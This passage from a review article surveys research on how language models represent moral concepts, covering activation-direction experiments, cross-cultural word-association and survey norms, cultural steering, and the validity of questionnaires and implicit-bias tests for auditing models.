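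The price results are harder to interpret because nobody asked people to rate the objects' prices. The paper's human figure of 0.05 for economic value is the correlation between people's moral ratings and actual shop prices, which shows only that the sentences were well balanced. People might also value a clock less if it hangs next to someone selling fake medicine. In addition, the models with the strongest effect were mostly those whose price ratings were least accurate. Gemma 3 4B's price ratings were unrelated to the real prices and followed morality almost exactly. A model that can't estimate the price of a Patek Philippe has to base its rating on something else, and the moral content is the most striking part of the sentence. If morality also affected the same models' ratings of how heavy each object is, that would point to distraction by the moral content rather than confusion between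 kinds of value.

### Flipping the morality direction

Cho and colleagues also examined the activations of several open models. They computed a morality direction from 48 very good and 48 very bad actions, and similar directions for grammar and price. In Qwen2.5 7B, sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of up to 0.75. The correlation between morality and price was 0.37 in an early layer but −0.80 in a middle one. The negative correlation does not fit easily with the model's answers, in which bad actions went with low prices. A sentence's position along a direction at one layer therefore does not reliably predict the model's answers.

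To test for a causal role, the researchers changed the activations *x* while the model was rating sentences:

*x*′ = *x* − α(*d* · *x*)*d*

Here *d* has a length of 1. If an activation's component along the morality direction is 3, α = 1 reduces it to 0 and α = 2 changes it to −3. The researchers used α = 2 because α = 1 did not give reliable results.

Flipping the direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between its moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68, as expected. It also moved the model's grammar ratings closer to people's and raised the correlation between its price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently. The researchers conclude that moral information had been interfering with the other judgements.

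That is probably right, although flipping a direction is an odd way to remove interference. If goodness had been pushing the price ratings up, a reversed signal should push them down, which would be just as wrong. Flipping may have worked because the researchers changed only one layer at a time, so the reversed signal cancelled out what other layers contributed. Removing the direction from every layer at once would be a cleaner test.

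### Confusion, or the evaluation dimension at work

One would expect a model that has learned how people use words to show some overlap between kinds of goodness. In people's ratings, evaluation combines moral goodness with pleasantness and beauty, and Gemma's embeddings became less like those ratings when whitening reduced the overlap. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from ordinary text, where people call deeds, meals and sentences "good", and they also found it in models without instruction tuning. On this view, a model that associates kindness with beauty is not making a mistake, because people do the same.

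Letting moral content affect an answer is a mistake when the question doesn't depend on morality. People may find the word "fraud" ugly and still recognise that a sentence about fraud is grammatical. Judging by their answers, Claude Opus 4.6 could set moral content aside in this way, but Qwen2.5 7B often could not. Claude is a closed model, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the same overlap exists inside it and later layers correct for it. Cho and colleagues suggest that the overlap may exist in closed models, because separate OpenAI and Google models that produce embeddings for whole texts showed it strongly. But those embeddings contained little usable information about grammar, so they are weak evidence about the chatbots.

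Overlap between a model's moral direction and pleasantness doesn't show that the model confuses the two, but it does limit how an auditor can label the direction. Pushing a model along a "care" direction may also make everything in the text seem nicer, in which case a change in its answers would be poor evidence about care.

Grammar and price were convenient choices for Cho and colleagues because both have clear right answers, but pleasantness is more likely to be confused with morality in an audit. Their sentence design would allow a stricter test than Ramezani and colleagues' word-by-word comparison of polarity with valence. Researchers could describe good actions that are unpleasant, such as cleaning a stranger's infected wound, and bad actions that are enjoyable, such as taking a lavish holiday on stolen money, and have people rate how moral and how pleasant each one is. If a direction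 ranked cleaning the wound above the holiday, that would be much better evidence that it represents morality.

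## Norms from different cultures and what they show about models

Most participants in the studies so far were English speakers, and many were Americans. To test whether a model's moral concepts resemble those of people in Beijing or Buenos Aires, researchers need norms from those places. The largest sets of word associations come from the Small World of Words, the project behind the English norms. Its *Research resources* offers data in five other languages for download, and the table adds the main collections from elsewhere.

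| Norms | Words | Respondents | Years | Access | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch associations | 12,571 | 100 per cue | Published 2013 | Free for research | More than ten years old |
| Mandarin associations | 10,024 | 30,504 | 2016–2023 | Free for research | Taboo words masked or deleted |
| German associations | 5,877 | 22,026 | 2012–2025 | Free for research | 71% women, mostly graduates |
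| Rioplatense Spanish associations | – | 70 per cue | Released 2022 | Free for research | Mainly Argentina and Uruguay |
| Slovenian associations | 1,000 | Over 1,100 | Up to 2024 | Free for research | About 20 people per cue |
| Cantonese associations | 2,420 | 10,693 | 2014–2019 | Not among the project's releases | Young, highly educated sample |
| Taiwanese Mandarin associations | 1,200 | 1,200 | – | Searchable online | Students only, one response per word |
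| Associations in seven European languages | 62 | 1,439 | – | Open | Very few words |
| Osgood's cross-cultural atlas | About 620 | Teenage boys in 30 cultures | Published 1975 | In print | Half a century old |
| EPA dictionaries of affect control research | Varies | Usually 25 or more per word | Since the 1970s | Public | Different words and years in each country |
| Japanese moral dictionary | 718 terms | – | 2018 | Public | Built from an American list |
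| Moral foundations survey | 36 questions | 90,802 in 48 countries | – | Questionnaire public | Online samples |

The Cantonese figures come from *Discovering the structure and organization of a free Cantonese emotion-label word association* (Wong, Fang and colleagues, 2022), the Taiwanese figures from *CLAD*, and the seven-language figures from *Free Association Database for a 62-Word Dataset Including Emotion and Colour Terms*. *From Word to World* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports 10,192 cues for the Mandarin set, slightly more than the cleaned version contains.

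### What the collections leave out

None of the released Small World of Words sets is in Arabic, Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian or an African language. The project has announced a Japanese version, and older word-association sets cover a few thousand words in Korean and Japanese. *Global and Local Features of Semantic Networks* uses Hebrew norms from a different task, in which people had a minute to give as many responses to each word as they could. For most of Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, researchers can compare models with survey answers but not with a large set of word associations.

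The existing sets also have gaps that matter for moral concepts. The Mandarin team masked 85 taboo words in the responses and deleted 19 taboo cues, even in the uncleaned version. If these include words about sex or politics, the set will understate how strongly people associate some concepts with moral disapproval.

A language model corrected some of the human responses in the German set, which is an unusual problem for anyone comparing people with models. Aeschbach and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to correct the roughly 3% of responses that other spelling checks had failed to recognise. In a test, 66% of its corrections were right. The raw responses are available, and an auditor should use them for those cases.

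The most common responses are much the same across the languages that have norms. "Money", "water" and "work" are among the top ten in all or nearly all of the six released sets. Aeschbach and colleagues also built networks of equal size for five of the languages and found similar numbers of links and similar distances between words. But networks with the same overall shape can still link a word to different things, for example "divorce" to "sin" in one and to "lawyer" in another.

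### A word that does not translate cleanly

Comparing cultures usually means treating a word and its translation as the same cue, which is risky for a word like "shame". Wong and colleagues describe earlier studies that grouped emotion words by meaning. Shame belonged with sadness in Indonesian and with fear in Dutch, but formed its own group in Chinese and Japanese. If Indonesian and Dutch participants rated their words for shame differently, they might have different attitudes to the same feeling, or they might be rating two different feelings.

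Psychologists call the missing condition measurement equivalence: the same score has to mean the same thing in both groups. For a survey question, they often write a person's answer in group *g* as

*x* = *τ<sub>g</sub>* + *λ<sub>g</sub>η* + *e*

where *η* is how much the person really cares about, say, purity, and *e* is random error. *τ<sub>g</sub>* is the group's starting point on the question, and *λ<sub>g</sub>* is how strongly the answer depends on the concern. Comparing averages is fair only if both numbers are the same in the two groups. Suppose people in two countries care equally about purity, with *η* at 3 and *λ* at 1, but the translation sounds harsher in one language and lowers *τ* from 0 to −0.5. The averages will be 3 and 2.5, and the difference comes entirely from the wording.

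Literal translation can also place a word under the wrong moral concern. The Cantonese word 陰功 (*jam1 gung1*) literally means "merits from the netherworld", but people use it to express pity and sadness. Someone compiling a moral dictionary from literal meanings might put it under sanctity, although its use has more to do with care.

### Translated moral dictionaries

The Japanese version of the original Moral Foundations Dictionary has 718 terms, more than twice as many as the English list, according to *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*. Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues tested it in *Development and Validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary* (2018) by asking Japanese participants to describe situations that followed or violated each foundation. The dictionary assigned the descriptions to the right foundations. They also report that people who scored higher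 on a moral foundations questionnaire used more of the dictionary's words, but only for harm and fairness. A count of the dictionary's words is therefore weak evidence of how much a writer cares about loyalty, authority or sanctity, the foundations on which cultures are more likely to differ.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used a quicker method for the eMFD. It machine-translated the dictionary into five languages, translated the results back into English and measured how similar the returned words were to the originals. The average similarity was 0.81 for Hindi, 0.78 for Russian, 0.76 for Spanish, 0.74 for Chinese and 0.68 for Arabic. Native speakers checked doubtful cases. High similarity shows that a word came back from translation much the same, but not that it has the same moral weight in both languages. The translated words also keep the scores that came from American readers.

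The same limit applies to comparisons across many languages. *The (moral) language of hate* reports that, over 25 languages, hateful words were closer in meaning to purity words than to words for any other moral foundation. But the moral words in all 25 languages were translated from one English list, so the study could not have found moral concerns missing from that list.

Whole posts keep their moral meaning in translation better than single words do, presumably because the context shows which meaning the writer intended. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 tweets and Reddit posts into Polish for about $200. Readers of the English versions had already given the posts moral labels. Skórski trained classifiers to detect each moral foundation and measured how often a classifier scored a random post with the label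 higher than a random post without it. The English and Polish results typically differed by only one or two percentage points.

The main classifier used LaBSE, a model trained to give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so some of this agreement came from that training. A second model, which Skórski trained separately on each language, also did about equally well in both. No labelled Slavic collection existed before, and the result supports using translated posts to train a Polish classifier. It doesn't show whether Polish readers would apply the same labels, because the people who labelled the posts read them in English.

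### For and against universal dimensions

Using evaluation, potency and activity would avoid some of these problems if people everywhere organised meaning along these dimensions. Osgood and his colleagues designed their cross-cultural project to test this without translating American scales. In each culture, teenage boys supplied their own adjectives for 100 common nouns, along with the adjectives' opposites. The researchers made scales from these pairs and had other boys rate the nouns on them. Since the nouns were the same everywhere, the researchers could check whether they ranked similarly on, for example, a Japanese scale and a Finnish one. The scales fell into the same three groups across cultures, which is good evidence that the dimensions are shared, because nobody had chosen the adjectives in advance.

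However, the design favoured agreement. The participants were schoolboys of similar age, and the nouns had to have a translation in every language, which excluded concepts peculiar to one culture. Rating words between two opposites also makes people judge them in a way they may not otherwise use. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, add that shared dimensions do not imply that the same words define them in every language. They also cite psychologists who regard emotions as learned concepts, and research in which remote communities interpreted emotional expressions differently from Westerners, though this objection concerns emotions more than word ratings.

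The evidence therefore supports using the three dimensions as common scales, at least for people with some schooling, but it gives no reason to expect different cultures to rate the same concept similarly on them. For example, two cultures can both distinguish good from bad but disagree about whether "divorce" is good.

### Comparing whole dimensions between languages

Sikora and colleagues developed a way to test whether a dimension is organised similarly in two languages without matching words one by one. Their supervised semantic differential starts from word embeddings and people's ratings. For each number *j* in the embeddings, the simplest version computes

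*g<sub>j</sub>* ∝ *r<sub>j</sub>* / *s<sub>j</sub>*

where *r<sub>j</sub>* is the correlation between that number and the ratings across all rated words, and *s<sub>j</sub>* is the number's standard deviation. Together, the values of *g<sub>j</sub>* form a semantic direction along which the ratings tend to rise. Unlike the directions made from antonym pairs, this one uses thousands of rated words.

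The researchers found such directions for valence, arousal and dominance in English and Polish, and for valence and arousal in French. They used older, fixed word embeddings, which other researchers had rotated into a common space so that translations lie close together. The table gives 95% intervals for the cosine between the directions in two languages, where 1 means they are identical.

| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
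|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.64–0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 | – |
| Polish and French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | – |

Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is mostly shared, while arousal and dominance differ more. The English and Polish figures support this, but for Polish and French, valence is no better aligned than arousal. The French ratings covered only about 1,000 words, compared with 13,500 for English. Directions estimated from few words are noisy, which lowers the cosine. Randomly reducing the English and Polish lists to 1,000 words would show how much of the drop comes from the small French list.

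To interpret the differences, the researchers looked for groups of words that lie towards one language's direction and away from the other's. For dominance, the Polish groups included monarchs and warlords, while the English groups included kitchens, toilets and paperwork. Other groups were clearly artefacts, such as Polish town names and Québécois surnames. One English group for valence contained "unblocked" and "indeffed", which are Wikipedia editors' jargon. The researchers rightly treat the groups as hypotheses to test with people. They suggest extending the method to morality, but that would require moral ratings of thousands of words in each language.

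### Dai and colleagues' test of cultural associations

Free-association norms allow a more direct comparison of models with several cultures. Dai and colleagues selected 881 cues that appear in both the English and the Mandarin data and ranked the responses to each cue separately for the United States, the United Kingdom, Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) and China. They were looking for differences like the one for "red", which made some British participants think of anger, as in "seeing red", while Australians were more likely to think of red tape.

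The researchers tested the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They wrote in the prompt that people often think of the following words when they hear the cue. They then ranked possible responses by the probability that the model assigned to them within the next few tokens, rather than sampling answers.

They scored the ranking with position-weighted recall, which gives more credit for people's most common responses. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is people's *i*-th most common response and the list has *N* words, then

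PWR@K = Σ<sub>i</sub> (1/*i*) · I(*a<sub>i</sub>* is in the model's top K) / Σ<sub>i</sub> (1/*i*)

where both sums run from 1 to *N*, and I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Suppose people's three most common responses to "steal" are "thief", "money" and "crime", and the model's top K includes "thief" and "crime" but not "money". The score is (1 + 1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 0.73. If the model had missed "thief" instead, its score would be 0.45, although it would still have found two of the three words.

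The real lists averaged about 14 words, so a model limited to its top three could score at most about 0.56. The table gives the results for the top 20, which avoid this limit, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Oceania | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain prompt | 42.5 | 35.9 | 33.7 | 24.0 |
| Llama, prompt naming the culture | 61.0 | 49.3 | 45.9 | 29.8 |
| Llama, trained on associations | 76.1 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 32.1 |
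| Llama, trained with cultural steering | 80.1 | 61.9 | 58.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen, plain prompt | 35.9 | 30.0 | 28.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen, prompt naming the culture | 50.7 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen, trained on associations | 68.3 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen, trained with cultural steering | 72.1 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 58.8 |

With the plain prompt, both models matched Americans best and Chinese people worst, and Dai and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards American culture. The second row for each model casts some doubt on this. Llama's American score rose by more than 18 points when the prompt said it had an American background, which should hardly have mattered if it already answered like an American. The longer prompt also told the model to answer directly with an associated word, which probably kept it from continuing with filler. Much of the plain-prompt score may therefore reflect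 how well a base model followed the task.

Qwen's Chinese score rose from 24.1 to 42.8 when the prompt named the culture, and passed its British and Oceanian scores. So Qwen had learned many Chinese associations that the plain prompt did not bring out.

### What the steering achieved

Dai and colleagues then trained both models on people's responses to 70% of the cues and tested them on the rest. Their method, CultureSteer, also adds a small adjustment for each culture *c* to the numbers *h* that the model produces just before it chooses a word:

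*h*′ = *h* + ε*hW<sub>c</sub>*

*W<sub>c</sub>* is a table of weights trained for that culture, and ε is 0.001. The researchers present the method as a way to reduce cultural bias.

Scores rose for every culture, but most of the improvement came from ordinary training on human associations. For Llama and the United States, training without the cultural adjustment produced about 34 of the 38 points gained. The adjustment made a large difference only for Qwen and China, where it added 14 points.

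CultureSteer made both models better at predicting each group's associations, but it also widened the gap between their American and Chinese scores. Llama's American score was 18.5 points above its Chinese score before steering and 46.6 points above it afterward. Qwen's gap grew from 11.8 to 13.3 points.

### Sample size, language and culture

Sample size may explain the ranking of the three English-speaking groups. The American lists come from about 59 people per cue, the British from about 9 and the Oceanian from about 8. With nine people giving up to three responses each, many of the 14 words on a list will have come from only one person each, so their order is largely arbitrary and no model could predict it well. Dai and colleagues could measure this effect by splitting the American participants into groups of nine and scoring the model on each group's lists. If Llama's score then fell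 to around 36, there would be no reason to say that it favours Americans over Britons.

The low Chinese scores may be due to the amount of Chinese text in training, at least for Llama. Meta does not include Chinese among the eight languages that Llama 3.1 officially supports, and Qwen did much better than Llama on China in every condition except the plain prompt. Sample size cannot explain the low scores, since the Chinese lists are based on about 37 people per cue.

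To separate the effects of language and culture, Dai and colleagues translated the Chinese cues and responses into English and used an English prompt. Llama's score barely changed, from 24.0 to 23.8, while Qwen's fell from 24.1 to 15.3. They infer that the main differences come from culture, not language. Qwen's result suggests otherwise, because its score fell by more than a third when only the language changed. For Llama, the benefit of an easier language may have offset the effect of errors in the translated lists.

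A fairer test would also translate the American lists into Chinese. If Llama predicted the translated American associations as badly as the Chinese ones, language would explain the gap. Scores are also hard to compare across languages, because each score averages the probabilities of a word's tokens, and the same idea can take a different number of tokens in each language.

The study also provides little evidence about morality in particular. Only 16 of the 881 cues were about law, 11 about religion and 42 about emotions and values, and the researchers used just 30% of each group for testing. They report that Qwen was closer to Chinese associations on values and Llama was closer to those of English speakers, but this finding is based on about 13 cues.

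### Models compared with EPA ratings from four continents

*Cultura Ignota*, a conference abstract from August 2026, makes a similar comparison using EPA ratings. The researchers compared ratings they collected from ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini in 2026 with ratings that people in North America, Asia, Africa and Europe gave between 1980 and 2015. They conclude that the models' ratings are distinct from those of every human culture they examined, and describe the models as performing an "alien" culture.

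The abstract gives no figures, so we can't tell how large the difference is. Combs and colleagues found that models exaggerated American, French and German ratings, and a model that does this could look unlike every culture even if it ranked words exactly as people do. The newest human ratings were also 11 years older than the models' ratings. It would help to know how much two human cultures, or two surveys of the same country, differ on the same measure. The models could still lean American, since a model can be far from every culture but closest to the United States.

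### Estimating moral concerns in 48 countries

Surveys cover many more countries than word associations do. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, compares models' estimates with answers to the revised moral foundations questionnaire. The questionnaire measures six concerns, with equality and proportionality in place of fairness, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study uses answers from 90,802 people, which the researchers adjusted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

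Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes the method. The team asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer every question, and repeated each request ten times. They ran similar tests with Llama models and Gemini Pro. For each country, they summarised the error as a distance:

*d* = √(Σ<sub>f</sub> (*m<sub>f</sub>* − *h<sub>f</sub>*)²)

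where *m<sub>f</sub>* is the model's estimate for concern *f*, and *h<sub>f</sub>* is people's average. A model that is off by half a point on all six concerns has a distance of 1.22, and so does a model that is off by 1.22 points on purity alone.

The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate concern for care and underestimate concern for purity. Their estimates were furthest from people's answers in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, where word-association norms are also scarcest. The study also surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries and prompted the models, both in local languages, and the models still underestimated the moral concern of non-Western populations. A second questionnaire, based on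 the rival theory of morality as cooperation, showed the same pattern in 63 countries.

Dolan notes that the online participants may be more educated and globally connected than other people in their countries. Another possible problem is that people in some countries may agree more readily with any statement, which would raise all six scores and look like stronger moral concern. A model that predicted lower scores would still be wrong about the survey, but it might be less wrong about people's morals. The second questionnaire would have the same problem if people answered it in the same way. Subtracting each country's average from its six scores would show whether the models also get the relative importance of the concerns wrong.

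These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the team asked them to describe other people rather than give their own judgements. Zewail, one of the researchers, told UMass Amherst in a March 2026 article that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. The study gives good grounds for that advice, at least for the models it tested.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

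Newer models make related mistakes. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who had judged how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as laughing, kissing and reading a newspaper, were in each of 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for all 150 combinations. Many of these norms are about manners more than morality, but the models are much more capable than those in the other studies.

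The average estimates from the models varied less between societies than people's average ratings did, with a standard deviation 43% to 49% as large. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical combination, their estimates correlated with people's ratings across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33.

The weak correlations are the more serious problem. Someone who knows little about how societies differ should make estimates that lie close together. Estimates have the smallest average squared error when their standard deviation equals the true one multiplied by their correlation with the truth. With correlations of about 0.3, the models' estimates should have varied about 30% as much as people's ratings. They varied more than that, so spreading them out further without more knowledge would make them less accurate.

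The models were more accurate for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues found that accuracy was higher for behaviours that people criticised as vulgar, and suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity. If so, models might also represent cultural differences over sexual morality more accurately than those over everyday fairness or respect.

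Estimates were somewhat more accurate for richer, more developed societies, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for how typical each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied.

### Changing the language, or leaving out the country

A model's answers to moral questions change with the language of the prompt, but the changes may not match the moral differences between people. Prompting a model in the language of the people being studied, as is often suggested, is useful only if they do. Aksoy (2024) gave the revised moral foundations questionnaire to four older models in eight languages, including Arabic and Farsi, and found considerable variation between languages. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with two large international surveys, and found that the judgements varied with the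 language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries.

Eriksson and colleagues found that using local languages modestly improved models' correlations with people's ratings in 16 societies, by 0.04 to 0.12. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided an especially clean test because participants in both countries had received the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. Using Arabic doesn't specify which of the many Arabic-speaking societies a person lives in.

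When the team also asked for ratings without naming a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth model, the US estimates were second closest. These default answers were not especially close to Americans' actual survey responses, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness out of 90 societies.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models with Chinese and American participants on the moral foundations questionnaire and the World Values Survey, and found that all the models answered more like the Americans. With only two countries in the comparison, a model has to be closer to one of them, which complicates the claim that models have American values. A model could be closer to Americans than to Chinese people and still resemble Canadians or Swedes more than either.

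## Are the tools valid for language models?

A test is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. Psychologists have checked this for moral questionnaires, free association and rating scales by studying people, and their results do not automatically apply to language models. The case for auditing models with word tasks consists of four claims:

1. Moral questionnaires mislead, because models have met the questions in training and react to their wording.
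2. Tasks with single words avoid these problems.
3. A model's answers to such tasks reflect how it represents the concepts, and not just a habit of answering.
4. That representation affects what the model does.

An accurate audit could still be useless. For example, if a model's moral associations were unrelated to how it behaves, they wouldn't help a company decide whether to let the model advise its customers.

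### Reliability and kinds of validity

A reliable test gives much the same result when nothing relevant has changed. For language models, this means in part that prompts with the same meaning should produce consistent scores. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on models, calls this parallel-forms reliability.

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, so psychologists also look for evidence of validity. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with other measures of the same or a related quality. It has discriminant validity if it does not simply measure something else, usually valence in the case of moral words. It has ecological validity if its scores match behaviour in realistic situations.

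Low reliability limits the other kinds of evidence. If *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the reliabilities of two measures, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe between them is

*r*<sub>observed</sub> = *r*<sub>true</sub> × √(*R*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>2</sub>)

If the true correlation between a model's moral associations and its moral choices is 0.8, but both measures have a reliability of only 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.4. A weak correlation between a test and behaviour may therefore mean that the two are unrelated, or only that the measurements are noisy.

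### Moral questionnaires

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a test of sexism and a test of racism. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the answers. When they rephrased the questions, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. Replacing a colon with a question mark left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged in most models. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism test.

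The researchers also compared the models' test scores with their behaviour. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users. For morality, they gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld the moral foundation at stake. The scores had weak or negative correlations with behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but heavily praised women's warmth in its letters for them. Larger models within a family tended to score lower on racism than smaller ones, yet their housing recommendations were more biased.

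Jung and colleagues conclude that the scores do not reflect behaviour. Their evidence is strong enough to justify distrusting the questionnaires, but it does not rule out a connection, because they compared only 16 models and matched each test with only one task. With so few models, even a true correlation of 0.4 could easily appear as zero.

A direct question about women or race may trigger the caution that developers have trained into a model, while a request to write a letter may not. If so, an indirect test might work better. *One Model, Many Morals* does not treat answers to the moral questionnaire as direct evidence of a model's moral orientation, because the answers vary with the language of the prompt.

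The claim that models have memorised the questionnaire is less certain. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models the names of four questionnaires and the number of each question, and asked for the exact text. They then measured the similarity between the embeddings of each answer and the real question. For the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the average similarity was 0.17. A short definition of the relevant foundation, which can be written without any memory of the question, scored 0.30, so most models evidently could not recite the questionnaire.

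The exceptions were recent, powerful models. GPT-5 supplied the missing keyword in 81% of the moral questions, compared with an average of 35%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to reproduce the text in 93 of 96 attempts, but reproduced it almost perfectly in the other three.

Nearly all the models could also identify which foundation a question was about, and many could choose answers to produce a particular score. Han and colleagues count both abilities as contamination. But someone who had never seen the questionnaire could guess that a question about suffering concerns care, and work out how a very caring person would answer. These abilities show that a model can adjust its answers to give a particular impression, whether or not it has memorised the questionnaire.

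### What word tasks avoid

The best evidence that indirect tasks reveal more than direct questions comes from research on social bias. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. For example, when a question did not make clear which of two people was at fault, GPT-4 gave the correct answer (not enough information) 98% of the time. They then gave it a task modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which it had to write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each word in a list.

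If *N*(*s*, *X*) is the number of words from category *X* that the model pairs with label *s*, the bias score for labels *a* and *b* and their stereotypical categories *A* and *B* is

bias = *N*(*a*, *A*) / (*N*(*a*, *A*) + *N*(*a*, *B*)) + *N*(*b*, *B*) / (*N*(*b*, *A*) + *N*(*b*, *B*)) − 1

In one run, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype. In another run, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". Across eight models, the average scores showed stereotypical bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

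*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports the same contrast. Seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but most paired "transgender" with negative words and "cisgender" with positive ones, in both English and Spanish.

This word association test makes the model choose between two labels, so it doesn't measure free association. It also works best when the model answers without reflection. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models reason first lowers their bias on the test, though not in every case. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own pairings after a single follow-up prompt, whereas GPT-4 had largely failed to notice such bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to check its answers. An audit with reasoning switched off may therefore describe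 associations that a model would correct in ordinary use.

Wording also affects the results of word tasks. In a Dutch version of the word association test, naming the social groups in the prompt instead of hinting at them raised the bias score by 0.36.

### Published word norms in the training text

The Small World of Words, large sets of word ratings and the moral dictionaries are all public, so models' training data may include them, just as it includes questionnaires. There seems to be no published test of whether models have memorised the rating norms. A researcher could easily adapt Han and colleagues' method by asking a model for a word's exact average rating in a named set of norms, or for the fifth most common response to a cue and the number of people who gave it.

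Indirect evidence suggests that models are not simply reproducing the norms from memory. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) studied ten recent open models in *Machine individuality* and found average correlations with published human ratings of only 0.48 to 0.67, depending on the model. A model that had memorised the ratings should show a much higher correlation. Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) note in *To Words and Beyond* that models can estimate valence and concreteness without special training but need it to estimate the age at which people learn a word, although norms for that are public too. The association networks of the three models in the "LLM World of Words" lacked most of the links in the human network.

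None of this rules out partial memorization, such as of the most common response to each cue. That would make a model look more like people than it is, so it is a bigger concern when a model agrees with the norms than when it departs from them. A good check would be to collect people's responses to words that no published norms cover and see whether the model matches those equally well.

Memorising a moral dictionary would probably do less harm, because researchers usually apply the dictionary after the model has given its associations, and the prompt doesn't mention it. The problem is more serious if they ask the model which moral foundation a word belongs to.

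### Separating a model's concepts from its response habits

Suppose one model rates most words as more immoral than another does. It might have a stricter moral outlook, or it might just favour low numbers. Kriegmair and Wulff tried to separate the two by having ten open models rate about 107,000 words on up to 14 qualities, including valence, arousal and morality. Each model rated each word five times, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. They treated every rating as a sum:

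*y<sub>ijk</sub>* = μ + τ<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + ι<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>ijk</sub>

Here μ is the overall average rating, and τ<sub>i</sub> is how far the models' shared rating of word *i* lies from that average. β<sub>j</sub> is model *j*'s general tendency to give high or low ratings. ι<sub>ij</sub> is the remaining difference specific to model *j*'s rating of word *i*, and ε<sub>ijk</sub> is random variation between repeated ratings.

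The following ratings, on a scale from 1 (immoral) to 9 (moral), are invented to show how this works.

| | traitor | gambling | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Model B | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Word's average | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 |

Model B rates both words higher, and its average is 1 point above the overall average of 4. The average rating for "gambling" is 1.5 points above the overall average, so we would expect model B to rate it 4 + 1 + 1.5, or 6.5. Its rating is 7, which is half a point more lenient than expected. By the same calculation, its rating for "traitor" is half a point harsher than expected.

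On average, the shared view of the words accounted for 32.1% of the variation in ratings, and the models' particular views accounted for 16.9%. General tendencies and random variation accounted for the remaining half or so. Particular views accounted for the least variation in ratings of valence (4.8%) and the most in ratings of how masculine or feminine a word is (34.0%). A model's deviations on one quality were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other qualities than from other models' deviations.

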